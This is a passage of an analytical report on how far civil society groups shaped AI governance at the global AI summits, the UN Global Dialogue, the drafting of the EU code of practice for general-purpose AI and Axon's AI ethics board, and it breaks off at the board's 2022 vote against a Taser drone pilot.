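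The Paris summit also produced Current AI, a foundation that funds open-source tools and high-quality datasets for public-interest uses, with money from several governments, philanthropies and companies. Staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that had signed the Bletchley communique, praised Current AI's aims but worried about its independence, since Google and Salesforce were among its core partners. Gaia Marcus, the institute's director, hoped that Paris had "given us the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society participation, but was disappointed that governments had done so little to build incentives for safety.

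Her disappointment also shows why it is hard to say whether civil society as a whole has gained. A group that cares mainly about workers' rights or market power could regard the move from "safety" to "action" as progress, while one that wanted tests of dangerous capabilities before release was worse off after Paris than after Seoul.

### New Delhi: open doors and a closed day

India's AI Impact Summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first to admit the general public. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives its recorded attendance as 600,000, against just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The British government's figure for Bletchley is about 150, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the Bletchley and New Delhi figures measure different things. Bletchley's counts people invited to a conference, while New Delhi's covers a five-day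 event that anyone could attend. The New Delhi figure is almost no guide to how many people could speak to a minister.

The organisers still have a strong case that this summit gave civil society the widest access so far. Before the summit, the Indian government set up expert engagement groups and working groups, and published the working groups' results. It accredited preparatory events run by outside bodies and put civil society sessions into the official programme. India was also the first host from the Global South, and officials said they wanted to give the region a voice. Even critics accept part of this case. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that participants at a later workshop said organisations from the Global Majority (roughly, Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) had taken part in a way that earlier summits had not allowed. The Global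 Network Initiative promotes free expression and privacy, and its members include technology companies as well as rights groups.

On the summit's fourth day, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to an audience including heads of state and the chief executives of major technology companies. The organisers did not allow civil society to attend. Hickok and colleagues conclude that civil society's place at the summit was "granted" rather than negotiated, so a host can easily withdraw it.

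Security can explain at most part of this. Governments keep large crowds away from heads of state, but the organisers admitted the chief executives and could have admitted a few civil society delegates on the same terms. At earlier summits too, according to Deshmukh and colleagues, organisers consistently reserved the second day for closed conversations between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants.

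Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had signed the Bletchley communique, criticised the fourth-day exclusion while speaking on the summit's only all-women panel. They add that the organisers had scheduled the panel as the last session of the last day, in a remote room. Counting civil society's speaking slots would give that panel the same weight as a speech before the heads of state.

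More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration. Hickok and colleagues find it weak on human rights and note that it has no way to track voluntary commitments, though they say many people welcomed its language on sovereignty and access to AI resources. These gaps matter more than the missing seats on the fourth day, because attending would have helped the groups little if the text had already been settled.

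Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* is harsher. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, said strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights was "woefully absent from the start". This is hard to reconcile with the accredited sessions, unless she meant that the engagement was weak or did not focus on rights. She also judged the whole summit series "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". She is clearly right about binding protections, since none of the four summits produced any. A defender of the summits could reply that they were not designed to make law and should be judged by whether they made laws elsewhere easier or harder to pass, but there is little evidence on that.

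A month before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked whether civil society should engage at all, given that the most effective campaigns against AI companies were national or local. They decided the summit might still be worth contesting because its themes gave critics a chance to put forward their own versions of ideas such as democratisation. This is a modest reason to attend, but it holds even if critics don't change the summit's declaration.

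### The UN Global Dialogue, July 2026

The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. Unlike the summits, it has a written mandate, which requires "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" among governments and other stakeholders. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

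Reports of its size vary. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, put it at 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries the next day. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Some figures may count registrations and others the people who attended. None shows how many participants came from civil society.

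Civil society had more chances to shape the preparations for the UN dialogue than at any summit. The co-chairs consulted online, in person and in writing. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions, and that more than half of all written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The UN also invited non-governmental bodies to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. Rebecca Finlay, who has led the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, spoke as a co-chair of the safety discussion.

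Other non-government speakers appeared in the main plenaries. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote in the final plenary. He told delegates that he felt "a bit uneasy" because they were under pressure to build new AI institutions before they had got internet governance right (APC, 2026). So the organisers didn't give the platform only to people who would praise the process.

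The groups had made unusually specific requests, so readers can check many of them against the record. Thirty-two organisations signed the April letter on procedure, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for a standing agenda item on human rights and for recommendations on AI uses that governments should prohibit, often called red lines. After the meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) set out what five coalitions wanted the co-chairs' summary to include.

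| Request | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| At least half of rotating session time for non-government speakers | Three and a half hours of governmental plenaries on the programme, and two and a half hours of plenaries shared with other stakeholders |
| Published reports on how the organisers dealt with each contribution | Participants were still asking the day after the Dialogue how the organisers used their input |
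| A standing agenda item on human rights | Human rights was one of four themes in 2026; the coalitions found the discussion of it uneven |
| Prohibitions or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance | None among the co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence" |
| Recognition that human rights law already applies to AI | The co-chairs wrote that human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |
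| Attention to AI's environmental footprint | Absent from the four areas |

The plenary hours come from two programmes, eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for the first day and the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* for the second. They are only a rough guide to how long civil society spoke. Civil society shared the plenaries with ministers, companies and UN officials, but non-government speakers had further time on panels and in the thematic sessions.

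The difference in wording on human rights matters because a government that breaks a law that already applies is in the wrong today, while a government that must only *consider* human rights can do so and then act as it likes. Campaigners can quote the co-chairs' phrase, which appears in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but it gives them little they can enforce.

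The format may have filtered out the stronger demands. Co-chairs seeking convergence among 163 delegations will tend to leave out anything several delegations oppose, and a ban on biometric mass surveillance would trouble governments that practise such surveillance. Aneja and Gupta raise a more basic objection: the Dialogue has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They also note that the United States stayed out or on the margins, so even a strong summary would have had less effect on the country where many of the largest AI companies are based.

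Several groups also complained about procedure. In a discussion the next day, recorded in Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, they said they had had no chance to engage and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. This public admission makes it easier for critics to demand better next time, though new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will run the second session in New York in May 2027.

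The groups' softer language after taking part is weak evidence of co-optation. Two of the five coalitions behind the read-out, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had also issued a joint statement for the meeting. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes their complaint that AI development had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". By 31 July they were commending the co-chairs for their "careful stewardship". Fear of losing access could explain the change, but diplomats and campaigners routinely thank the chair, and a text that five coalitions have to agree on will usually be milder than one written by two. The read-out also kept the hard demands, including red lines and binding standards, and still criticised "colonial patterns" in AI development.

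### Is there a participation paradox?

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which civil society gets more and more invitations to speak but remains largely excluded from setting agendas and making decisions. The evidence differs for each of the three parts of this claim.

Civil society speaks more at these meetings than it used to. It had a handful of seats at Bletchley, and has since had official sessions in New Delhi and a keynote at the UN. Jason Pielemeier, who co-wrote the March 2026 article on the paradox, was a panellist at the UN Dialogue four months later.

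The claim about agendas is only partly right. Britain set its objectives alone, but France put outsiders on a steering committee and the UN consulted on its themes. The agendas also moved towards subjects that many groups had asked for, such as work, public-interest AI and inequality between countries, though it is unclear how much the groups caused this. India had obvious reasons of its own to discuss access to computing power, as France did to discuss market concentration. The UN consultation was also fairly narrow, because the General Assembly's resolution had already listed the subjects and the co-chairs' four proposed themes regrouped them. Civil society could influence the emphasis and format, which gave it some limited influence over the agenda.

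Civil society had no vote on any of the summit declarations. At the UN Dialogue there was nothing to vote on, because governments themselves only made statements that the co-chairs then summarised. Being left out of decisions matters more at the summits, where some results depended on companies' consent. At Bletchley, AI developers agreed a testing plan with governments, and at Seoul they made the commitments that became the summit's best-known result. Governments could publish any declaration they liked without civil society's consent.

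This may not be much of a paradox. An extra panel takes only a room and an hour, but a host that shares the drafting could lose a sentence it cares about. You'd expect hosts to offer panels much more freely than a share in the drafting, whether or not they meant to neutralise anyone.

Hickok and colleagues aren't neutral observers, as their organisations run a programme to increase participation in these meetings and would gain from a larger role. Their description is still fairly accurate, and participants at a meeting in Geneva the day after the UN Dialogue held much the same view. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that they saw a clear gap between participation and agency, and found it largely unclear how their contributions affected outcomes.

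### Demands for Geneva 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Civil society groups began pressing Switzerland early. On 6 May 2026, more than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government attended an online workshop that the Swiss communications office co-hosted with the Global Network Initiative and a research centre in Delhi. Officials told them that the format, date and scope were still undecided.

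The participants wanted a formal role in setting the agenda and an explanation of how their suggestions affected decisions. They also asked for travel funding and for working groups instead of the usual panels. To keep commitments from being dropped between summits, they proposed a public register listing who was responsible for each one and its deadline, along with interim reviews and some independent monitoring. Alanoca and Okolo also want civil society to help design the agenda. Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together, and a permanent body to provide continuity between hosts.

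Swiss officials have used encouraging language. At the UN Dialogue, the minister Albert Rösti spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports human rights online. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports him saying that the coalition wanted genuinely multistakeholder processes and that the UN should set an example in its own practices. Switzerland will now have to meet that standard in its own processes.

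The Swiss government set the summit's strategic direction on 12 August. It put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying it out and planned to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the event, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Groups had spoken to officials three months before, earlier in the process than the British letter-writers, but the government still chose the direction.

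The register is probably the easiest of the demands to win. Governments and companies would only have to write down what they had already promised in public, and Swiss officials have said they want continuity between summits. The register would also help groups that are not admitted to the summits, because anyone could use it to check whether a promise had been kept. A formal share in setting the agenda is much harder to win, since the host would have to accept subjects that its most powerful guests would rather avoid.

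## Who was heard when the EU drafted its code for general-purpose AI, and what changed?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test of civil society's influence than the summits because anyone can compare its three published drafts with the final text of 10 July 2025. Providers, the companies that develop such models and place them on the EU market, sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

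### How the drafting worked

The AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024 and called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, nine months later. The AI Office, a new unit inside the European Commission, organised the work. On 30 July 2024 it invited companies, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics to apply to take part. A public consultation that summer drew 427 submissions, and on 30 September the office held an online opening meeting for nearly 1,000 people.

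The office also appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text and ran four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright for all providers. The other three covered the most capable models, which the Act says may pose "systemic" risks. One of these dealt with assessing those risks, one with reducing them by technical means, and one with how companies should govern themselves. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs say in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests.

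None of the 13 represented civil society. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs of the three safety groups say their experience comes from industry, academia and policymaking. But two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, worked at non-profit research institutes. If civil society is defined broadly enough to include such institutes, part of it was helping to write the code while the rest commented on it.

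According to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and opened a survey for written comments, which closed on 15 January. The working groups met online that week. A week later the chairs held workshops for providers only, and met a subgroup of the AI Board, where the member states sit. They summed up this drafting round in a plenary on 27 January and published the third draft on 11 March. Participants had until 30 March to comment.

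This timetable was fast for an organisation with one person working on the code. The comment period on the second draft lasted 27 days but included Christmas and New Year, and the one on the third lasted 19 days. The chairs were short of time too. They warned in the second draft that an unchanged passage might be one they hadn't reached yet, and that they might later drop a suggestion they had accepted. A demand's absence from one draft is therefore weak evidence that the chairs had rejected it.

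The number of general feedback forms submitted fell from 354 on the first draft to about 229 on the second and 158 on the third. Some of that decline may have occurred only because many of the later comments went into a separate form for the risk-assessment group.

Once the chairs had finished, the Commission and the member states could accept or reject the code but not edit it. A member of the European Parliament later complained that the code seemed to exempt providers from keeping some of the energy records the Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. A group that wanted different wording therefore had to persuade the chairs, either directly or through someone the chairs listened to.

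### Who had access to the chairs?

For most of the process, providers had a channel to the chairs that other participants lacked. The European Commission (2024) announced this at the outset, saying in its call for participants that it would invite providers, as the "main addressees" of the code, to dedicated workshops in every drafting round, in addition to the plenary. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before the first draft came out. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the chairs would put guiding questions to the companies, based for instance on their consultation responses. Providers could thus help set the agenda before other participants had a text to react to.

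Most of what outsiders know about the other participants' experience comes from an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also monitors lobbying. The two groups interviewed insiders, some of them anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 US companies were invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of all the companies invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops.

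In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through the online platform Slido, and others upvoted them. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though sources said officials sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, the freedom-of-expression group, said they could only react to speakers with emojis. Participants sometimes had to apply for speaking slots to discuss documents that the AI Office hadn't yet shared.

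These rules were especially hard on specialised groups. In a vote among hundreds of people, a narrow question about book contracts will usually lose to a broad one about safety. Civil society, academics and small firms far outnumbered the providers, which should have given them an advantage in the voting, but they needed to coordinate to use it and didn't know who else was in the meeting. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

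Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. The European Commission said in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned to invite these groups, and companies that build on others' models, to additional workshops. Civil society got one workshop, when the providers' workshops were already in their fourth round. Van der Geest said officials told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

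The Commission's own announcements confirm the main finding, that providers had separate workshops, so it doesn't depend on the interviews. The description of the meetings does rely on participants, and those quoted by name were mostly unhappy with the process. Still, van der Geest and Pfister Fetz described specific rules on the record, and officials could easily have corrected any errors. The Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published.

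The claim about minutes is also fairly well supported. The Commission had promised all plenary participants high-level minutes of the provider workshops, but sources told the investigators that participants never got them. The Commission has minutes of several workshops held during the drafting, but a researcher was still requesting them under the EU's access-to-documents rules in early 2026. Without the minutes, civil society groups didn't know what the companies had argued and so couldn't respond.

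The Commission rejected the charge after the investigation was published. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that nobody received any "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call for participants, which explicitly gave providers an extra channel. Regnier may have meant that everybody could use the surveys and the working groups. That would be true, but it leaves out the workshops the critics had complained about.

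Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers. If 15 US companies made up nearly half the provider list, there were a little over 30 providers among nearly 400 organisations, or about 8%. But the other 92% included European companies, small businesses and academics, and did not form a united opposition. Participants also did not vote on the text, so headcount mattered little. Influence depended on whether the chairs heard and understood an argument, and providers had the advantage there.

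There are decent reasons to give providers more time. They know what a safety test costs and which measures are technically feasible, and the code needs their signatures. The AI Act also lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". This difference gives some support to Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, who told the investigators that the arrangements were a compromise.

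None of this explains why civil society had to wait until March for a single workshop. Another online meeting in November would have required few resources and taken nothing from the companies. It would have helped the smaller groups most, since they often had only one or two people to follow the whole process.

### What happened to four demands?

The table tracks four subjects on which civil society groups or rightsholders pressed the chairs. "Harmful content" here means child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

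| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and other fundamental rights | Large-scale, illegal discrimination is on the list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic; other rights risks are in a weaker tier | Discrimination joins the weaker tier, "for potential consideration" | Discrimination stays off the mandatory list, but providers must look for risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks |
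| Harmful content | Child abuse content is in the weaker tier; providers document any methods they use to deal with such material in training data | Weaker tier | Named among the examples of risks to look for; providers still document any methods for detecting it in data |
| External evaluation | A separate commitment on external risk assessment | A separate commitment on independent external assessors | Required, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the provider can't find qualified evaluators |
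| Copyright | Due diligence on datasets obtained from third parties | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them | No measure on third-party datasets; safeguards against infringing output and a contact point for complaints |

Rights groups lost most on discrimination. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the chairs to broaden the discrimination risk by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It argued that "large-scale" could make small minorities a lower priority, and that "illegal" was too narrow because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models. The chairs kept both words in the second draft. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks signatories had to address, along with cyber offences and chemical, biological, radiological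 and nuclear risks. Three months later the chairs removed discrimination from that list.

The final text restores part of this. Every signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offences; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that providers compile a list based on types of risk that include public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it. This falls short of the duty to test for discrimination that rights groups wanted, but it is better than the third draft because the provider must describe its search to the AI Office, which can then question its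 conclusion.

The third draft weakened a duty on child abuse material that was already weak. According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the second draft listed content of this kind only among the "other risks" that signatories had to consider. The third draft changed "for consideration" to "for potential consideration". The comparison therefore doesn't quite support the complaint in the civil society participants' joint letter that the third draft had made measures against this material voluntary.

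The second draft's documentation duty was also modest. A provider would describe "any methods implemented", "if any", to address such material in its training data and show the description to regulators on request, so a provider with no methods could comply by stating that it had none.

External evaluation fared comparatively well. A non-profit representative who worked on the code told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back on it, but far less than on copyright. The chairs kept the external evaluation requirement in every draft, although the exceptions in the final text leave room to argue about when one model is as safe as another.

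Copyright holders did worst. Google and Microsoft argued in their lobby papers that the early copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft replaced due diligence on third-party datasets with reasonable efforts to obtain information, and the final text has no such measure. Under the third draft, a company could make reasonable efforts, learn nothing and still use the dataset, so the Commission understated the change when it said that the draft kept the core copyright measures "in a simplified and clearer form". Authors also didn't get the title-by-title account of works used in training that Nina George of the European Writers' Council wanted. Without it, they can't tell whether a company respected their opt-out.

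In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), the signatories also answered companies' long-standing argument that many harms are better dealt with downstream, by whoever builds a product on the model. They said that the AI Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks, whatever duties others have, and cited an existing industry taxonomy of hazards as proof that providers could do so. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) partly adopts their position. It binds only providers, but they agree that their assessments should cover, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the systems and software into which others may build the model.

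Whether the code as a whole was weak depends on the baseline. Civil society lost ground compared with the second draft but gained some compared with what companies were already doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices".

### Did lobbying remove discrimination from the list?

Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. This is much better evidence of influence than anything from the summits, because the request was specific and the earlier text did not treat the risk as optional. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies got what they wanted through lobbying.

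Another explanation is legal. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, discrimination doesn't qualify, because a small, weak model can discriminate as well as a large one. Helping someone build a biological weapon does qualify, since only a very capable model could do it. A chair who read the definition this way would have moved discrimination even without Google's influence.

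CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this reading. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, list harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. It would be odd for lawmakers to include an example that their definition excluded. But recitals only guide interpretation and can't override an article, so the chairs could reasonably have chosen either reading.

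The legal reading fits the rest of the list reasonably well, because a model's ability to manipulate people probably grows with its capabilities. So the match with the lobby papers doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The companies may have convinced the chairs with a good argument, which would still be influence, though of a more ordinary kind.

The chairs' backgrounds may also have mattered. The four risks that remained are the ones AI safety researchers tend to study, and several of the chairs came from that field. Safety researchers and rights groups both count as civil society under the usual definition, but the process seems to have served safety researchers better.

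### Reporters Without Borders leaves and others stay

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and the false information that language models systematically produce. It saw these as threats to the public's right to reliable information. It walked out of the drafting process in April 2025.

By the time the organisation left, it had few formal chances to influence the code, since written comments had closed on 30 March and the chairs were working on the final version in private. Its exit also had little effect on the participation figures the Commission publicised. In the July announcement, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission credited 13 independent experts with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including civil society organisations.

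The groups that stayed published their objections instead. CDT (2025) posted a copy of the joint letter in March, while there was still time to change the text. The signatories identified themselves as civil society participants in the code, so the letter put their dissent on record, as the Bletchley communique had done for its signatories.

It's impossible to say which tactic worked better, because the groups wanted overlapping things and the chairs finished the text after hearing from all of them. The final text mentions freedom of information and false content among the examples of risks that providers should look for, but neither subject is on the mandatory list. Reporters Without Borders and the signatories of the letter could both claim some credit for the mention.

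When the Commission published the code, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She probably had companies in mind, since the AI Data & Analytics Network quotes her going on to invite all providers to sign. But rights groups were stakeholders too, and they had written to her that the third draft didn't meet their needs. The formal announcement used the more cautious phrase "with input from", which doesn't imply that anybody was satisfied.

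### Who caused the late changes?

Between March and July the chairs strengthened the treatment of fundamental rights, reversing the direction of the previous round. Civil society had asked for this, and so had eight current and former members of the European Parliament, who told Virkkunen of their "great concern" about the optional risks and could speak with some authority about what Parliament had meant by the law. The member states also had influence, because the AI Board had to assess the finished code and the chairs met its members during each round. The chairs had always described the drafts as provisional, so they may have changed their minds without much prompting.

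Others were pushing the opposite way. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code, and Bloomberg reported that the mission called it excessively burdensome. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end, months after everyone else's last chance to comment. If they are right, this late access didn't stop the text on rights from improving. It may have helped keep discrimination off the mandatory list or remove the measure on third-party datasets, but no public record shows whether it did either.

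Officials told civil society at its only workshop that just minor changes were possible. If this was an accurate account of the chairs' plans, someone later persuaded the chairs to go further, most likely governments, members of Parliament or others who could complicate the code's approval. But officials may have said it to keep expectations low, or may not have known what the chairs intended.

Even if Parliament's letter persuaded the chairs, civil society could have influenced the text by informing the politicians. Politicians rarely have time to compare drafts of a technical code line by line, but participants did, and they knew which clause had moved and when the comment period closed. Taking part can be valuable even when a group has little influence over the drafters, if it passes on what it learns to people with more power. Showing that this happened here would require dated correspondence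 between the groups and the politicians, or working versions of the text from April to July.

The companies had threatened not to sign the code, and the chairs accepted several of the changes that the big companies asked for, but not every company signed in full. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

### The complaint about the consultants

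The French consultancy Wavestone led the group that supported the drafting, which also included the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the think tank with technology companies among its members. Wavestone had agreed in 2023 to help companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and it received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the code. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.

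How much these ties matter depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said the contractors mostly handled communications and prepared meetings, which gave them little room to slant the text. But sources also said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments before these went into the drafting. That work is more sensitive, because 13 part-time experts can't easily read hundreds of submissions in full within a few weeks, and a summary can omit or play down an argument without misquoting it. No one has produced evidence that this happened, but comparing the summaries with the original submissions would test it directly.

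Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports their argument that the Commission's own tender barred contractors whose work might suffer from conflicting interests, and that the Commission should have rejected a consultancy with a commercial stake in the rules. The Ombudsman had already warned, in a 2020 case, about giving policy contracts to firms with an interest in the market concerned. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the two groups said the Commission hadn't answered the questions they sent after their investigation.

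Eighteen months later there is no sign of a published decision. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes the three ongoing AI inquiries that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, listed in spring 2026. They concerned technical standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and gaps between the code and the AI Act, including on energy. None concerned the consultants. She may have closed that complaint by then or never opened an inquiry into it, so its absence from the list doesn't show which side was right.

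The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the end of the inquiry into the energy complaint on 8 October 2026. As the title suggests, she encouraged the Commission rather than finding against it, and the Ombudsman cannot compel a change. Such a complaint can put pressure on the Commission and force it to explain itself, but it's a poor substitute for getting the wording right during drafting.

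### Have later EU processes been more open?

The Commission began work on another code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, in November 2025. It again used independent chairs, working groups and successive drafts. The first code showed that access can be good or bad under this structure, so its reuse doesn't establish whether civil society fared any better. Judging that requires knowing whether groups met the chairs before the first draft, received a list of participants, and saw the minutes of meetings they couldn't attend. It remains unclear how far the Commission improved on these points.

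The evidence on technical standards is firmer, and it isn't encouraging. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a tool to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the standards. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how those bodies work. If a standard for general-purpose models eventually replaces the code, rights groups may have to argue again to have their concerns included in the text, this time in committees that publish less than the code's chairs did.

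## Do company advisory boards restrain AI companies or protect their reputation?

No law requires AI companies to set up advisory boards, and companies rarely publish the advice they receive. Outsiders usually learn what a board advised because the company agreed to a report, members resigned or somebody leaked it, so failed boards are probably over-represented in the public record. In the cases outsiders can check, companies mostly followed advice when they gave up little by doing so or when other people were pressing for the same thing.

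### Axon's board and the groups that declined to join

The best-documented board belonged to Axon, which makes Tasers and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it recruited outside experts to an AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board, which could advise on products but not approve or block them. Axon promised to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work.

Axon also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined. In April 2018, 42 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP, wrote to the new board instead. They called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical and said Axon must never offer it. They also warned that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities.

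Confidentiality put some of them off too. The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) explains in its first report that members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They had to keep quiet about a technology while Axon was developing it, but could discuss it freely once it was public. If Axon abandoned a product, they had to keep it confidential. If members talk a company out of a bad idea early enough, outsiders may never hear of it, so they may have underestimated this board's influence.

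The terms were otherwise unusually generous. Axon picked the first members, but the board suggested later ones and had to approve them. The Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board and largely set its agenda, for which Axon paid it $20,000. Each member could receive about $15,000 a year, though some declined the money or gave it to charity.

Axon also committed in writing to give the board a chance to discuss any new AI or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to discuss any ethically concerning product with the board before launching it. The board called these commitments its operating principles.

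### Face recognition in 2019

In June 2019 the board said police should not use face recognition on body cameras until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even then, it said, no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. The board left open whether using it this way could ever be ethical.

Axon accepted the advice. Complex quotes its chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that the company would not commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The 42 organisations had asked for a permanent ban, which neither the board nor the company endorsed.

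It's unclear how much the board changed. Axon had already told members that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries couldn't have supported continuous scanning through an officer's shift. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, also held back from using body cameras to pick out faces proactively, and Axon's board had no authority there. Pressure from civil liberties campaigners probably influenced both companies. The board did get Axon to take a public position and give its reasons, which critics could later hold the company to.

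Members claimed other successes. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* credits the board with the hiring of a vice-president for community impact and the creation of a community coalition. Neither required Axon to give up a product. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) gives a better example of restraint, the withdrawal of a new software tool for collecting data from social media sites. Members have an interest in believing their service achieved something, but they listed these gains while denouncing the company and had little reason to flatter it.

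### The Taser drone and nine resignations

Axon's advisory board spent more than a year considering Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which officers would use the weapon only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot.

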